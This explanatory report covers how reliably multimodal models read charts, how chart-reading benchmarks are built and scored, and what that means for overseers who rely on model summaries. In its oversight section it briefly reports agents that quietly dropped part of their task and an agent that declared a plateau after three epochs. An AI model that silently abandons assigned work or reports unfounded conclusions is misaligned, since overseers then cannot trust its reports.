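# How reliably multimodal AI models read scientific charts, and what that means for AI-assisted oversight

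## What reading a chart involves, and why overseers rely on models to do it

A multimodal model takes images as well as text as input and answers in text. The images people give it include charts, such as figures from scientific papers, screenshots of dashboards, and plots of another AI system's training progress. Suppose an engineer leaves a language model training overnight. In the morning, a script sends a multimodal model a six-panel figure with a request for a short status report. The panels plot training loss (the error that training tries to reduce), reward, accuracy on held-out questions, answer length, gradient norm (the size of the correction at each step), and processing speed. The model replies, "Training loss and reward are both improving steadily. Held-out accuracy levels off near 62% after step 4,000. None of the panels shows instability." The engineer reads the report without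 opening the figure.

Those sentences require very different amounts of chart reading. To get the one about accuracy right, the reader model (the multimodal model that looks at the chart and reports on it) must read two numbers from one line in one panel and judge the line's shape. To get the one about instability right, it must check all six panels, because a spike in any of them would make the sentence false. The engineer cannot tell from the wording how carefully the model did any of this. The engineer is the overseer here, the person who must judge an AI system and who relies on the model's report.

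### The parts of a chart

A chart's marks are the drawn elements that carry data, such as bars, points, lines and coloured cells. Readers use the axes and legend to turn these marks back into data. An axis is a scale along one edge, and its ticks are the labelled positions from which a reader judges the values in between. A legend pairs colours or line styles with names. A panel is one of several plots in the same figure, usually with its own axes. Readers have to combine the marks with the text, because a bar without an axis label doesn't show what it measures. *Multimodal Information Fusion for Chart Understanding*, a survey by Yi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), divides a chart's parts into graphical and textual components and attributes much of the difficulty of reading charts to joining the two.

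Designers can encode a number in several ways. In 1967 the French cartographer Jacques Bertin listed seven "visual variables", including position, size, colour and orientation. In 1984 the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill measured how accurately people read such encodings. According to *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026), people read position along a common axis most accurately, followed by position on axes that do not line up, then length, angle, area and finally colour. Accounts of the ranking vary a little, and *Toward a Machine Bertin* (Keith-Norambuena, 2026) ranks length and angle equally. The order largely held when other researchers repeated the experiments with online workers.

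Position and length are easy to confuse, but bar charts show the difference. *Evaluating Graphical Perception Capabilities of Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a task that presents the same data as grouped bars and as divided bars. Grouped bars share a baseline, so a reader can compare the positions of their tops. In a divided bar, the upper segments start at different heights, so the reader has to compare lengths. Reading a pie chart involves judging angles, and reading a heatmap involves judging a shade and looking it up on a colour scale.

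The engineer's six panels are all line plots, so they use the encoding that people read best. But *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* (2026) points out that axes, ticks and gridlines can raise or lower accuracy by themselves. An axis makes a height easier to estimate, while neighbouring bubbles can distract from the one being read. Some of the classic ranking of encodings may therefore reflect whole charts more than the encodings themselves.

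Keith-Norambuena's main complaint is that the design rules for charts come from experiments on people, and models may find different things hard. Early experiments with vision models did produce different rankings from the human ones. He adds that these rankings could change with the next generation of models, so it would be rash to base much on them.

### From a mark to a sentence

Long, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Decoding Operators*, treat chart reading as a chain of small operations, each with its own error. Their main example is a curve that shows, for each value on the horizontal axis, the share of the data at or below it. To find the median, a reader locates 0.5 on the vertical axis, moves across to the curve, then drops down to the horizontal axis. The researchers had people do each movement separately by dragging on-screen sliders, and estimated its bias (a consistent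 error in one direction) and spread. They then chained the operations to predict how people in an experiment by other researchers had estimated the average of a cloud of points. Of six ways of chaining them, one matched both the bias and the spread of the real answers, with nothing fitted to those answers. This is one successful prediction from a set of five operations, and it concerns human readers, but it makes it plausible that the error in a chart reading has parts that researchers can measure one by one.

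An error at one stage of reading a chart affects the later stages. Suppose the question is when the training loss first fell below 2.0. If the reader misjudges the height by δ where the curve has slope *s*, the answer shifts sideways by about δ/*s*, and reading down to the axis adds its own error. Late in training, loss might fall by only 0.01 per thousand steps, so a vertical error of 0.02, too small to notice on the page, shifts the answer by two thousand steps.

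Long and colleagues told their participants exactly which movement to make on which curve. The engineer's reader model gets no such help, so its chain starts earlier and ends later. For the sentence "Held-out accuracy levels off near 62% after step 4,000", it runs roughly like this:

1. Find the panel. Accuracy is one of six, and the reward panel beside it also has a line that climbs and flattens.
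2. Find the mark. Say the panel holds two lines, one for this run and one for last week's.
3. Match the mark to the legend. A single legend in the corner of the figure, serving all six panels, gives this run the darker blue.
4. Convert position to a value. The line ends a little above the tick for 60%, and "a little" has to become a number. This is value reading.
5. Compute. "Levels off" compares the slope before step 4,000 with the slope after it. Other sentences need a difference, a ratio or an average.
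6. Summarise. Thousands of plotted values become nine words.
7. Decide what deserves a check. Perhaps answer length doubled just as accuracy stopped rising. Nobody asked about answer length.

A mistake early in the chain does not make the later work look worse. If the model picks last week's line and reads it perfectly, the engineer gets an accurate number for the wrong run. *Chartography* (2026), a test of models on charts from professional work, similarly distinguishes recognising the relevant curve from tying a number to the exact mark or axis position that determines it. Models in that test could recognise the right curve but fail to tie the number to the right position, and their non-visual reasoning around the failed reading was usually sound. This is a problem for overseers, because the reasoning is the part of a report they can judge without looking at the chart.

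Step 7 differs in kind from the others. In chart question answering, the usual test, the tester gives a model a chart and a question, then scores its answer against a reference. The question typically names the quantity to look up, which removes much of the work of choosing. But an overseer often wants to hear about things in the panel that they would not have thought to ask about.

### How an image enters a model

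Before any of these steps, software has usually altered the image, shrinking it if it exceeds a certain size. According to *Vision*, Anthropic's guide for developers using its Claude models, a 3840×2160-pixel image is reduced to 2576×1449 pixels for Claude 4.7 and later models, and to 1456×819 for the others. At 1456×819, a line that was two pixels thick becomes less than one pixel thick. OpenAI's resizing depends on a setting. With GPT-6 Astra, "high" detail reduces a 2048×2048 image to 1600×1600, while "original" detail leaves it unchanged.

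Even images that look small enough can be shrunk. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of a page scanned at 130 dots per inch, which measures 1075×1520 pixels, about the size a page of a scientific paper might be. Neither side exceeds the limit for the standard models, but the page is still reduced to 924×1307 because a second limit applies to its total area. By default, the image is shrunk without any notice, and a developer who wants an error message instead has to request it.

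Next the software divides the image into small squares called patches, 28×28 pixels for Claude and 32×32 for OpenAI's patch-based models. Claude's count is ⌈width/28⌉ × ⌈height/28⌉, rounding up each division. If the engineer's figure was originally 3840×2160, it becomes 4,784 patches on the newer models and 1,560 on the others. Each of the six panels then gets about 800 or 260 patches, including titles and margins. Patch size partly determines how finely a model can read a position. Smaller patches would keep more detail but lengthen the sequence the model must process, a trade-off that *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) also describes.

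The next steps are easiest to see in models whose developers have published the design. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the typical arrangement. A vision encoder turns the patches into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent what the patches contain. A smaller component, the projector, converts these into the kind of vector that the language model uses for text. The language model then processes the image and text vectors together.

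Many designs also compress the image. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an open model from China that merges each 2×2 block of encoder features into one visual token, the unit that the language model receives. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, compresses more. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), its encoder divides an 896×896 image into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 tokens. Each token then represents a square of 56×56 pixels. A six-panel figure sent as one such image would get about 43 tokens per panel, which would have to represent the whole accuracy curve and the axis ticks.

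The language model receives these tokens in the same sequence as the words of the request. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors of Qwen 2.5 VL, an earlier model in the same family, as entering the context "like the embedding of any other token". An embedding is the vector that represents a piece of text. The sequence alone would not record the layout of the page, so the model attaches position information. In the newer Qwen3.5, this information preserves the two-dimensional coordinates of the visual tokens, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026).

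Keith-Norambuena describes a bar as a collection of patches that the model has to put together through attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on information from others. The model also has to learn to connect a legend in the top right corner to the line it explains, many patches away. He also thinks that models get much of their information about a chart from its printed text, which would make a labelled value much easier to read than an unlabelled point halfway between ticks.

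In their own guides, Anthropic calls the positions that Claude returns approximate and tells users to verify them, and OpenAI warns that its models may struggle with graphs in which colours or line styles vary. A large share of the line plots that machine learning researchers draw vary in this way.

### Who else looks at the chart

AI-assisted oversight here means that a person or team relies partly on another model's report to judge an AI system. They might need to judge whether a training run is healthy, or whether a published figure supports a safety claim.

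Overseers delegate chart reading to models mainly because there are too many charts for people to read. Weights & Biases, whose software many AI teams use to log their experiments, has an agent called ARIA that reads training runs and writes up what it finds. The product page, *CoreWeave ARIA*, advertises analysis of "thousands of runs and tens of thousands of metrics in minutes". This is a marketing claim, but it gives a fair idea of the scale, which is more plots than anyone will look at. Researchers who automate AI development face the same problem. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes a system in which one AI agent improves a model while a separate evaluator goes through the mass of raw observations and gives that agent short diagnoses.

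ARIA mostly avoids the difficulties above because it can find patterns without looking at a picture. The examples in Weights & Biases' *Overview* show it writing scripts that query the logged numbers from which a chart would be drawn. Keith-Norambuena, who wants more research on charts made for machines, concedes that perhaps the strongest practical objection to his programme is that there is no reason to give a model an image if the table exists. That is often true, but a figure in somebody else's paper usually comes without its table, and so does a screenshot of a dashboard whose logs the overseer cannot open.

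How much a misreading matters then depends on who else looks at the chart. In the best case, the overseer has the chart open next to the summary. If the summary gives 62% and the line plainly ends below the tick for 60%, the overseer can see the error at a glance. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported at ARIA's launch in June 2026 that it builds panels and reports the whole team can see, which suits this way of working. Anthropic's advice to review Claude's image interpretations also assumes the overseer has the image. But overseers may not look at a chart even when they have access to it, like the engineer who could have opened the six-panel figure at any time but didn't.

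An overseer who sees only the summary has much less to go on. They may notice a number that is absurd or that conflicts with something they know from elsewhere, but an omission gives them no such clue. If answer length doubled overnight and the three-sentence summary leaves it out, the engineer has no reason to ask about it. Something similar can happen even when no chart is misread. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, describes how researchers who followed a group of agents mainly through scores and summaries took three days to notice that several had quietly dropped part of their task.

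In the remaining situation, the reading triggers an action without a person making the decision at that moment. *AutoRL* (2026) describes a system in which four monitoring agents watch a live training run and diagnose problems, and other agents change the run based on what they find. Its stated aim is to reduce the need for people to monitor and intervene continuously. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes a simpler mechanism that uses the logged loss values. Every 30 seconds, it fits a curve of the form *a*·*t*^(−*b*) + *c* to the loss so far, where *t* is time, and extends the curve to the end of the run. If the forecast is confidently worse than the best earlier result plus a margin, the mechanism stops the run. People can dispute the curve or the margin, but both are written down, and anyone can rerun the calculation afterwards.

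A model's verdict that a line "has flattened" is much harder for a critic to check. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) describes an agent that was training a model to track points on a body. The agent stopped the run after three epochs (passes through the training data) because it concluded that progress had "plateaued", then switched to another method. That method did worse at first, but the agent let it continue. Three epochs is very little evidence for a plateau. An overseer checking the verdict later would have only those three epochs to look at, and would have to start the training again to learn what the fourth would have shown.

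## How chart-reading tests work and what current scores show

To measure how often a reader model gets charts right, testers collect many charts, write questions about them, settle on a reference answer for each question, and decide how close a model's answer must be to pass. The score is the share of answers that pass. Any of these choices can greatly change the same model's score, so a percentage means little unless one knows what the testers chose.

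### From generated charts to real ones

The first large tests used charts that software drew in bulk. FigureQA, from 2017, pairs them with yes/no questions built from templates, so random guessing would get half the answers right. PlotQA, from 2020, also relies on templates. When testers generate the charts, they know the number behind every mark, so nobody has to read the chart to produce the reference answer. Some researchers still use this method, and software produced almost all the figures behind the 3,284 questions in Roberts's *GRAB* (2025).

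Generated charts look alike, and so do questions from a template, so a model trained on thousands of them can do well on similar ones and still be poor at reading charts. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024), who built the CharXiv test, checked for this with 174 questions from older tests. In one variant they kept the charts and wrote new questions. In another they kept the types of question but swapped in charts of similar complexity from scientific papers. The proprietary models scored about the same. Most of the open models, whose developers had trained them on material from the older tests, scored much lower. One of them, SPHINX V2, fell from 63.2% to 28.7% when only the questions changed.

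ChartQA, from 2022, uses real charts, but they come from only four websites. Many have the value printed beside each bar or slice, so a model can often answer by reading the text. *ChartMuseum* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet write down the text on each chart without seeing the question, then answer the question from that text without the image. The model scored 74.1% on ChartQA this way, against 87.4% with the image. On the paper's own test, also called ChartMuseum, it scored 15.2% without the image and 61.3% with it.

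So the engineer from the last section can learn very little from a high ChartQA score, because training curves rarely have values printed along them. *Chartography* cites another test, ChartBench, in which scores dropped sharply when the testers removed the printed labels.

Wang and colleagues built CharXiv from figures in papers across eight subjects on the preprint server arXiv. Graduate students selected 2,323 charts, picking ones that looked different from those already chosen. Each chart comes with four descriptive questions, drawn from 19 templates, about features such as axis labels and the number of lines. One of the four can't be answered from the chart. A fifth question requires reasoning, such as comparing how far several curves fall. The students wrote this question separately for each chart, often starting from suggestions by GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model.

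In 2024 GPT-4o, then the best model on the test, answered 84.5% of the descriptive questions and 47.1% of the reasoning questions correctly. People scored 92.1% and 80.5%. Some descriptive questions were surprisingly hard for models. When asked to count the labelled ticks on both axes, people were right 92.9% of the time and GPT-4o 59.8%. Of the 24 models tested, 20 scored below 10% on this task.

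Two tests from 2025 widened the range of charts. *ChartQAPro* (Masry, Islam and colleagues, 2025) has 1,948 questions, written with help from models, about 1,341 charts from 99 sources, including 258 dashboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55.8% on it, compared with 90.5% on ChartQA. ChartMuseum has 1,162 questions about 928 charts. Thirteen computer scientists wrote the questions without help from a model, and each question took about 20 minutes, including review.

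Tang and colleagues also compared questions that depend on a chart's text with questions that depend on its visual features. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in their paper, correctly answered 87.8% of the text questions and 53.3% of the visual ones. People correctly answered 56 of 57 sampled visual questions.

### What counts as a correct answer

Multiple choice makes chart questions easier. On ChartQAPro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 78.0% of the multiple-choice questions and 53.6% of the ordinary factual ones when instructed to reason step by step on both. Each multiple-choice question has four options, so a blind guess succeeds a quarter of the time. If the model guessed whenever it couldn't solve a question, it would have to solve about 71% of them to score 78%, since 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.25 ≈ 0.78. Guessing would then explain about seven points of the 24-point gap.

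The answer options probably help with the rest. One question about a fall in hate crimes offers decreases of 10%, 15%, 18% and 20%, so a model that reads "roughly a seventh" off the bars can pick 15% with some confidence. The multiple-choice questions may also be easier, since people did better on them too (94% against 80%). Engineers who ask for a status report don't supply answer options.

Tests with free-form answers need a rule for near misses. The usual rule, which ChartQAPro inherited from PlotQA and ChartQA, accepts a number within 5% of the reference. Masry and colleagues defend it by arguing that nobody can read a value such as 1.5603 off an unlabelled bar. They require an exact match for years, since a 5% margin around 2008 would accept answers up to 100 years off.

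This tolerance grows with the value and does not depend on the axis range. On an axis from 0 to 100, a model may be off by 4.5 when reading a bar at 90 but by only 0.1 when reading a bar at 2, although the two bars are equally hard to read. Now suppose the axis of the engineer's accuracy panel runs from 58% to 64%, and the line ends at 62%. The rule would accept any answer from 58.9% to 65.1%, which covers nearly the whole panel. If last week's run ended at 60%, a model could report the two runs in the wrong order and still get full marks for both numbers.

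ChartMuseum avoids tolerances. When a chart has no printed values, Tang and colleagues ask either for a comparison with one right answer, such as which line falls fastest, or for the value of a mark that lines up with a labelled tick. This makes grading much cleaner, but a model can do very well without estimating a position between two ticks.

*Chartography* sets a separate range of accepted answers for each question that needs an estimate. For one contour map of wind speeds, the range is 140 to 150 miles per hour. For a children's growth chart with fine gridlines, the stated precision is half a centimetre either way. I think most professional chart readers would consider this the sensible approach, but it relies on an expert having read the chart correctly.

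On the growth chart question, a half-centimetre difference in the reference answer can decide whether a model passes. The question asks how tall a four-year-old girl at the 50th percentile is. The paper gives 101.0 cm, while Surge AI, the data company behind the test, gives 100.5 cm in its launch post. Both accept 100 to 101 cm, so both fail a model that answered 101.5. That range allows half a centimetre either side of 100.5, so failing the model was correct if 100.5 is the right reading. If the right reading is 101.0, the same tolerance would have let the model pass.

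In recent tests, another model usually compares each answer with the reference. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o because people can type Greek letters and mathematical notation in many ways, so simple text matching is unreliable. The judge for *Chartography*, Gemini 3.5 Flash, receives the question, the reference and the answer, but never the chart. This prevents it from replacing the expert's reading with its own, but also from detecting errors in the reference.

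Grading mistakes limit how high a model can score. Stanford AIMS Lab has published the results of 37 older models on each of CharXiv's 5,000 public questions. One question that none of them passed asks for the labels in a legend. Reka Flash listed the same three labels as the reference answer, in the same order, but got no credit. The only visible difference is a stray quotation mark in the reference answer. Surge AI believes that many of the remaining errors on older tests come from faulty reference answers. It gives no count and has a newer test to promote, but examples like this one make the claim believable.

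### Scores in late 2026

The table gives human scores, the best model score in the paper that introduced each test, and the most recent score. The November figure for CharXiv comes from *APEX Benchmarks*, the results page of Mercor, a company that hires experts to write tests and training data for AI. The July figures for ChartQAPro and ChartMuseum come from a comparison in *Chartography*, which lists them as scores without tools but does not name the models. The November figure for Chartography comes from Anthropic's product page for the model, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

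| Test | People | Best model in the original paper | Most recent top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv, descriptive questions | 92.1% | GPT-4o, 84.5% (June 2024) | – |
| CharXiv, reasoning questions | 80.5% | GPT-4o, 47.1% (June 2024) | – |
| CharXiv, all public questions | 89.8% | GPT-4o, 77.0% (June 2024) | Claude Opus 5.5, 96.4% (November 2026) |
| ChartQAPro | 85.0% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 55.8% (2025) | 72% (July 2026) |
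| ChartMuseum | 93.0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 63.0% (May 2025) | 86% (July 2026) |
| Chartography | – | GPT-5.6 Sol, 45.0% (July 2026) | Claude Fable 5.2, 73.4% (November 2026) |

CharXiv needs three rows because people report its scores in different ways. According to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, the company pools all 5,000 public questions, runs each model three times at maximum reasoning effort, and has Gemini 3.5 Flash grade the answers. Four fifths of those questions are descriptive. Weighted the same way, GPT-4o's two scores from 2024 combine to 77.0% and the human scores to 89.8%.

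Comparing Mercor's 96.4% with GPT-4o's 47.1% therefore exaggerates the progress, though the progress has been large. Even if Claude Opus 5.5 answered every descriptive question correctly, it must have got at least 82% of the reasoning questions right to score 96.4% overall. That minimum is above the human score of 80.5%.

The human scores may be unreliable too. For ChartMuseum, Tang and colleagues had six of the test's own question writers answer 100 questions that others had written, with three people per question, and scored the majority answer. An engineer working alone would probably score below the resulting 93%. Wang and colleagues suspect that grading errors or careless participants lowered the human score on CharXiv. When Masry and colleagues had a second person answer each ChartQAPro question, that person initially agreed with the question's writer only 66% of the time. They settled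 the disagreements by discussion, but the low initial agreement suggests that many of the questions were hard to answer or unclear.

By these numbers, models have passed the human score on CharXiv but were still below it on ChartQAPro and ChartMuseum in July. Those July scores are probably out of date. The official *ChartMuseum Leaderboard* can't be used to update the ChartMuseum scores because it lists only models from 2025 and earlier, with a top score of 63.3%.

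### Chartography

Chartography covers types of chart that the older tests mostly lack. Its 100 tasks include survival curves from medical trials, candlestick charts of share prices, contour maps, and Sankey diagrams, which show flows as bands of varying width. Working professionals wrote the tasks and had to supply the answer to each one, the steps that lead to it and, for estimates, an acceptable range. Three other experts then checked every task independently. Of the answers, 51 have a range, 25 are exact numbers, and 24 are names or categories.

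Many of the tasks require professional knowledge as well as the ability to read a chart. One task is to find the minimum width, at its far end, of a riprap apron, a bed of stones that keeps water from washing away the ground below a pipe. The pipe is 48 inches (4 feet) across and carries 73 cubic feet of water per second. The curve for that pipe size doesn't extend to a flow that small. An engineer would know to use the curve's lowest plotted value, 26 feet, and add the pipe's diameter to get 30. One model instead extended the curve beyond the plotted range to get about 32 feet, made up a formula that added three diameters, and answered 44.

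Wrong answers like this one do not all reflect bad chart reading, so a Chartography score does not measure value reading alone. The grading is also strict. One task asks for the three directions in which strong winds lasted longest, and a model that correctly named two of them got no credit.

In July 2026 the researchers ran 30 configurations of 18 models. Each model got the question and the chart in one message, with no tools, and tried every task 20 times. GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting came first with 45.0%. The others ranged from 9.0% to 39.5%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which also graded the answers, came third with 35.9%.

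Four months later, the best scores had risen by more than 25 points. Surge's leaderboard for *Chartography* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 71.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 71.0%. Anthropic also reports 71.0% for GPT-6 Astra, along with 72.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 73.4% for its own Claude Fable 5.2. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored only 44.8%.

Surge scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.3% and Fable 5.1 at 46.2%, while Anthropic scored them at 64.4% and 44.8%. Anthropic ran the models with their safeguards on, which may have lowered its scores if the safeguards interfered with a few of the biology or chemistry tasks. A difference of one or two points between two models on this test could easily come from who ran it.

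The researchers kept a task only if at least one frontier model failed it, which always pushes scores down, so the best model's 73% doesn't mean that it misreads a quarter of professional charts. Suppose experts write 300 good tasks and every frontier model solves 200 of them. The test then consists of the other 100. A model that can solve 240 of the original 300, or 80%, gets 40% on the test. These numbers are invented, and the paper doesn't report how many tasks the researchers discarded.

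The same selection undermines the contrast that Surge AI drew at the launch, between about 90% on academic charts and less than 50% on professional ones. Surge had removed the tasks that all its screening models could do, and CharXiv did not filter its questions this way. Professional charts may well be harder even so. There is also no human score for Surge's tasks, so nobody can tell whether a practising engineer or doctor would get 95% on them or 75%.

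*Chartography* reports the July result as 45.0 ± 1.1, a 95% confidence interval, but gives no formula. An interval that narrow can only cover variation between repeated attempts, where a model passes a task on one try and fails it on the next. Averaging over twenty tries removes most of that variation, but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The experts could have written a different hundred tasks, and running the same hundred more often cannot show how the model would have done on those.

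A rough calculation shows how much that matters. Let *p*ᵢ be the model's chance of passing task *i*, and let *p* be the average of these chances, here 0.45. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result then splits into two parts:

*p*(1 − *p*) = average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + variance of the *p*ᵢ

The left side is 0.2475. If the model always passed some tasks and always failed the rest, all of this would be variance between tasks, and the margin for 100 tasks would be 1.96 × √(0.2475 / 100), or 9.8 points. The published interval allows a slightly better estimate. If ±1.1 points reflects only chance across 2,000 attempts, the first term on the right is about 2,000 × (0.011 / 1.96)², or 0.063. That leaves about 0.185 for variance between tasks, which gives a margin of roughly 8.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol could plausibly have scored 37% or 53% on another hundred tasks of the same kind.

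The rise from 45% to 73% is far too big for this to explain, especially as both models faced the same tasks. But it could explain the order of the top few models in November, which are only two or three tasks apart. Some of the rise may have come from later models seeing the test in training, since Surge released the questions and answers in July. This becomes more likely the longer the answers stay online.

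### Do models remember the answers?

The same worry applies to CharXiv, whose public answers have been online since 2024. One way to check is to write new questions, as Mercor did with an extension of 150 expert-written tasks. Models scored lower on the new tasks. In August 2026, Mercor listed GPT-5.5 at 94.6% on the original and 82.7% on the extension. By November, it listed GPT-6 Astra at 95.8% and 85.1%, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, the leader on the extension, at 95.3% and 87.1%.

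With 150 tasks, the 95% margin on a score of 82.7% is about six points, so sampling error alone doesn't explain the drop. Models may have memorised some of the old answers, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the company stopped reporting scores on it because they increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen in training.

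But the new questions may be harder. Mercor explains how it runs the original CharXiv, but not how its experts wrote the extension or whether they tried to match the difficulty. Its other extensions suggest that they did not. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 44.9% on the original and 70.7% on the extension, so the extension was probably easier. Mercor's *Off-the-shelf data*, a catalogue of task sets it sells for training models, describes its extended coding test as both "harder" and "contamination-resistant", so a lower score on that test could reflect harder questions or the lack of memorized answers. Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that the public tests are no longer useful.

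A different mix of questions could produce the gap on its own. Suppose GPT-5.5 correctly answers 98% of CharXiv's descriptive questions and 81% of its reasoning questions. If there are four descriptive questions for each reasoning question, its overall score is 94.6%. The model would then score in the low eighties on an extension made up almost entirely of reasoning questions that were no harder than the old ones. Mercor does not publish the proportions of the two question types.

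The similar size of the drop across models is weak evidence that memorisation is not the main cause. Mercor's two lists give both scores for nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, and all nine lose between 8 and 12 points. If memorisation were the main cause, one might expect more variation, since companies differ in what they train on. The drops did vary on Mercor's extension of SWE-bench Verified, the coding test that OpenAI abandoned, where Claude Fable 5 lost 17 points and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost almost nothing. But the lists show only the models that did best on each extension, so a model that had memorised a lot of CharXiv and then scored badly on the new questions would not appear. Claude Opus 5.5, which leads on the original, is missing from the CharXiv list.

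Harder questions or a different mix probably explain much of the gap, and memorisation remains unproven. Comparing scores on the public and private parts of CharXiv would be a better test. Wang and colleagues published the answers for 1,000 charts and kept the answers for the other 1,323 private. The same people chose the charts and wrote the questions in the same way for both parts, so the difficulty should match. If GPT-5.5 also scored about 94% on the private part, memorised answers could not have raised its public score.

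## Reading values off an axis

The engineer's reader model can't rely on memorised answers, because last night's training curves are new. To report that held-out accuracy levels off near 62%, the model has to convert the height of a line into a number. CharXiv and ChartMuseum provide little evidence of how well models do this, since neither focuses on positions between ticks.

### Interpolation

On a linear axis, a reader needs two labelled ticks and a sense of proportion. If the ticks have the values *a* and *b*, and the mark lies a fraction *f* of the way from one to the other, then

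value = *a* + *f*(*b* − *a*)

If the ticks are at 60% and 64% and the line ends halfway between them, the formula gives 60 + 0.5 × 4 = 62%. It also works on an axis that starts at 58 or runs downwards, as long as the reader uses the printed labels and reads them correctly, including the number of zeros. Misjudging *f* by 0.05 gives an error of 0.2 percentage points anywhere on this axis.

Researchers use logarithmic axes for quantities that span several powers of ten. Each tenfold step, or decade, takes up the same distance, and the formula becomes

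value = *a* × (*b*/*a*)^*f*

Halfway between 100 and 1,000 is therefore about 316. A reader that treated the axis as linear would answer 550.

On a log axis, misplacing a mark by a given distance produces the same percentage error everywhere. If a reader places a mark *d* decades too high, its answer is 10^*d* times the true value, a relative error of 10^*d* − 1. *PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answered 300 for a point whose true value was 252.59. That is an error of log₁₀(300/252.59), or about 0.075 of a decade, and 10^0.075 − 1 is about 19%. If each decade took up 100 pixels, the model would have missed by only seven or eight pixels. On such an axis, a reader has to place the mark within about two pixels to stay within 5%, and within about one pixel to stay within 2%. The models generally recognised that an axis was logarithmic, but often failed to convert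 a position between two ticks into the right number.

Pixels and patches limit precision on linear axes too. On an axis that is 300 pixels tall and runs from 0 to 100, one pixel covers a third of a unit, one of Claude's 28-pixel patches covers 9.3 units, and one of OpenAI's 32-pixel patches covers 10.7.

Models can read more finely than one patch, because the vector for a patch can represent where an edge lies within it. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, gave the small open model InternVL3.5-8B bar charts with an axis about 314 pixels tall. Each visual token covered 28 pixels, or more than five units on the charts that went up to 60. The model still gave the exact whole number for 97% of the bars.

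Pixel size limits precision more strictly, although the blurred edge of a line can show its position to within a fraction of a pixel. On the 300-pixel axis, one pixel covers about 0.33 units, while 5% of a bar at 6 is only 0.3 units. A test with a 5% tolerance therefore requires better than one-pixel accuracy for values below about 6.7, and a test with a 2% tolerance requires it for values below about 16.7.

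### PlotGround

PlotGround, from October 2026, tests value reading almost in isolation. Each question names one mark in a scientific figure and asks for its value, such as the mean head-twitch count at a dose of 1 mg/kg in panel b. The figures come from bioRxiv, a biology preprint server where many researchers also deposit the tables behind their figures. Zhang and colleagues calculated the reference answers from those tables, so they could use real charts of many kinds and still know the value of each mark. Earlier tests of this sort largely used generated charts or covered only a few chart types.

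Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did most of the construction. It started with 10,540 preprints from 2025 that came with a data table, and matched figures to tables. For each panel in a sample of these figures, it worked out which rows, columns and simple operations would reproduce the plotted values. It rejected any panel where it had to guess, which left 3,894 of 22,541. The agent then wrote questions that used only words visible in the figure, and skipped panels with the values printed on them.

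This produced 1,205 candidate questions. Four people measured every target with WebPlotDigitizer, a program for extracting values from chart images. They flagged a question if their measurement differed from the reference by more than 2% or if they could not read the target reliably. A fifth person settled the 131 flagged cases. The final test has 1,119 questions from 1,066 preprints.

Sixteen models each got the whole figure, at most 1,600 pixels on its longer side, and one question. They had no tools and ran at their default settings. The table shows six of the models.

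| Model | Within 5% | Within 2% | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.5% | 73.8% | 1.0¢ |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.8% | 69.7% | 0.1¢ |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 65.7% | 0.4¢ |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.1% | 60.2% | 2.7¢ |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 38.2% | 8.4¢ |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp | 28.6% | 17.0% | 0.3¢ |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the sixteen models, was off by more than 5% on one question in eight and by between 2% and 5% on roughly another one in seven. Tightening the tolerance from 5% to 2% lowered every model's score by between 11 and 24 points. The images were usually good enough for 2% accuracy, since human reviewers using a measuring program came within 2% of the reference on 1,074 of the 1,205 candidates.

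The instructions allowed models to return an empty answer, but none of the sixteen ever did, even the one that was wrong 71% of the time. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model will decline to answer when it can't read a value.

PlotGround's questions are easier than questions about a random sample of scientific figures would be. The agent chose large, uncrowded marks where it could. It also read each target off the figure and dropped the question if its reading was at least 15% away from the calculated value. That step catches figures matched to the wrong table, but it also removes marks that Claude Sonnet 5, the model doing the reading, could not read to within 15%. Chartography selected for difficulty, keeping only tasks that at least one frontier model failed. At its default setting, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.5% on Chartography, compared with 87.5% on PlotGround. The two tests differ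 in other ways too, but an overseer who saw only one of these scores would badly misjudge the model's ability to read charts.

Models released since then would probably do better, given how quickly Chartography scores rose over the autumn. Another drawback of PlotGround for the engineer is that only 86 of its questions are about line plots, while 38% are about bar charts and 24% about volcano plots. A volcano plot shows how strongly each of many genes responded to a treatment and how statistically significant the response was, usually as a cloud of points with a few labeled by name. Among the five most common chart types, every model scored lowest on either volcano or scatter plots. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may struggle to find the named point among so many others.

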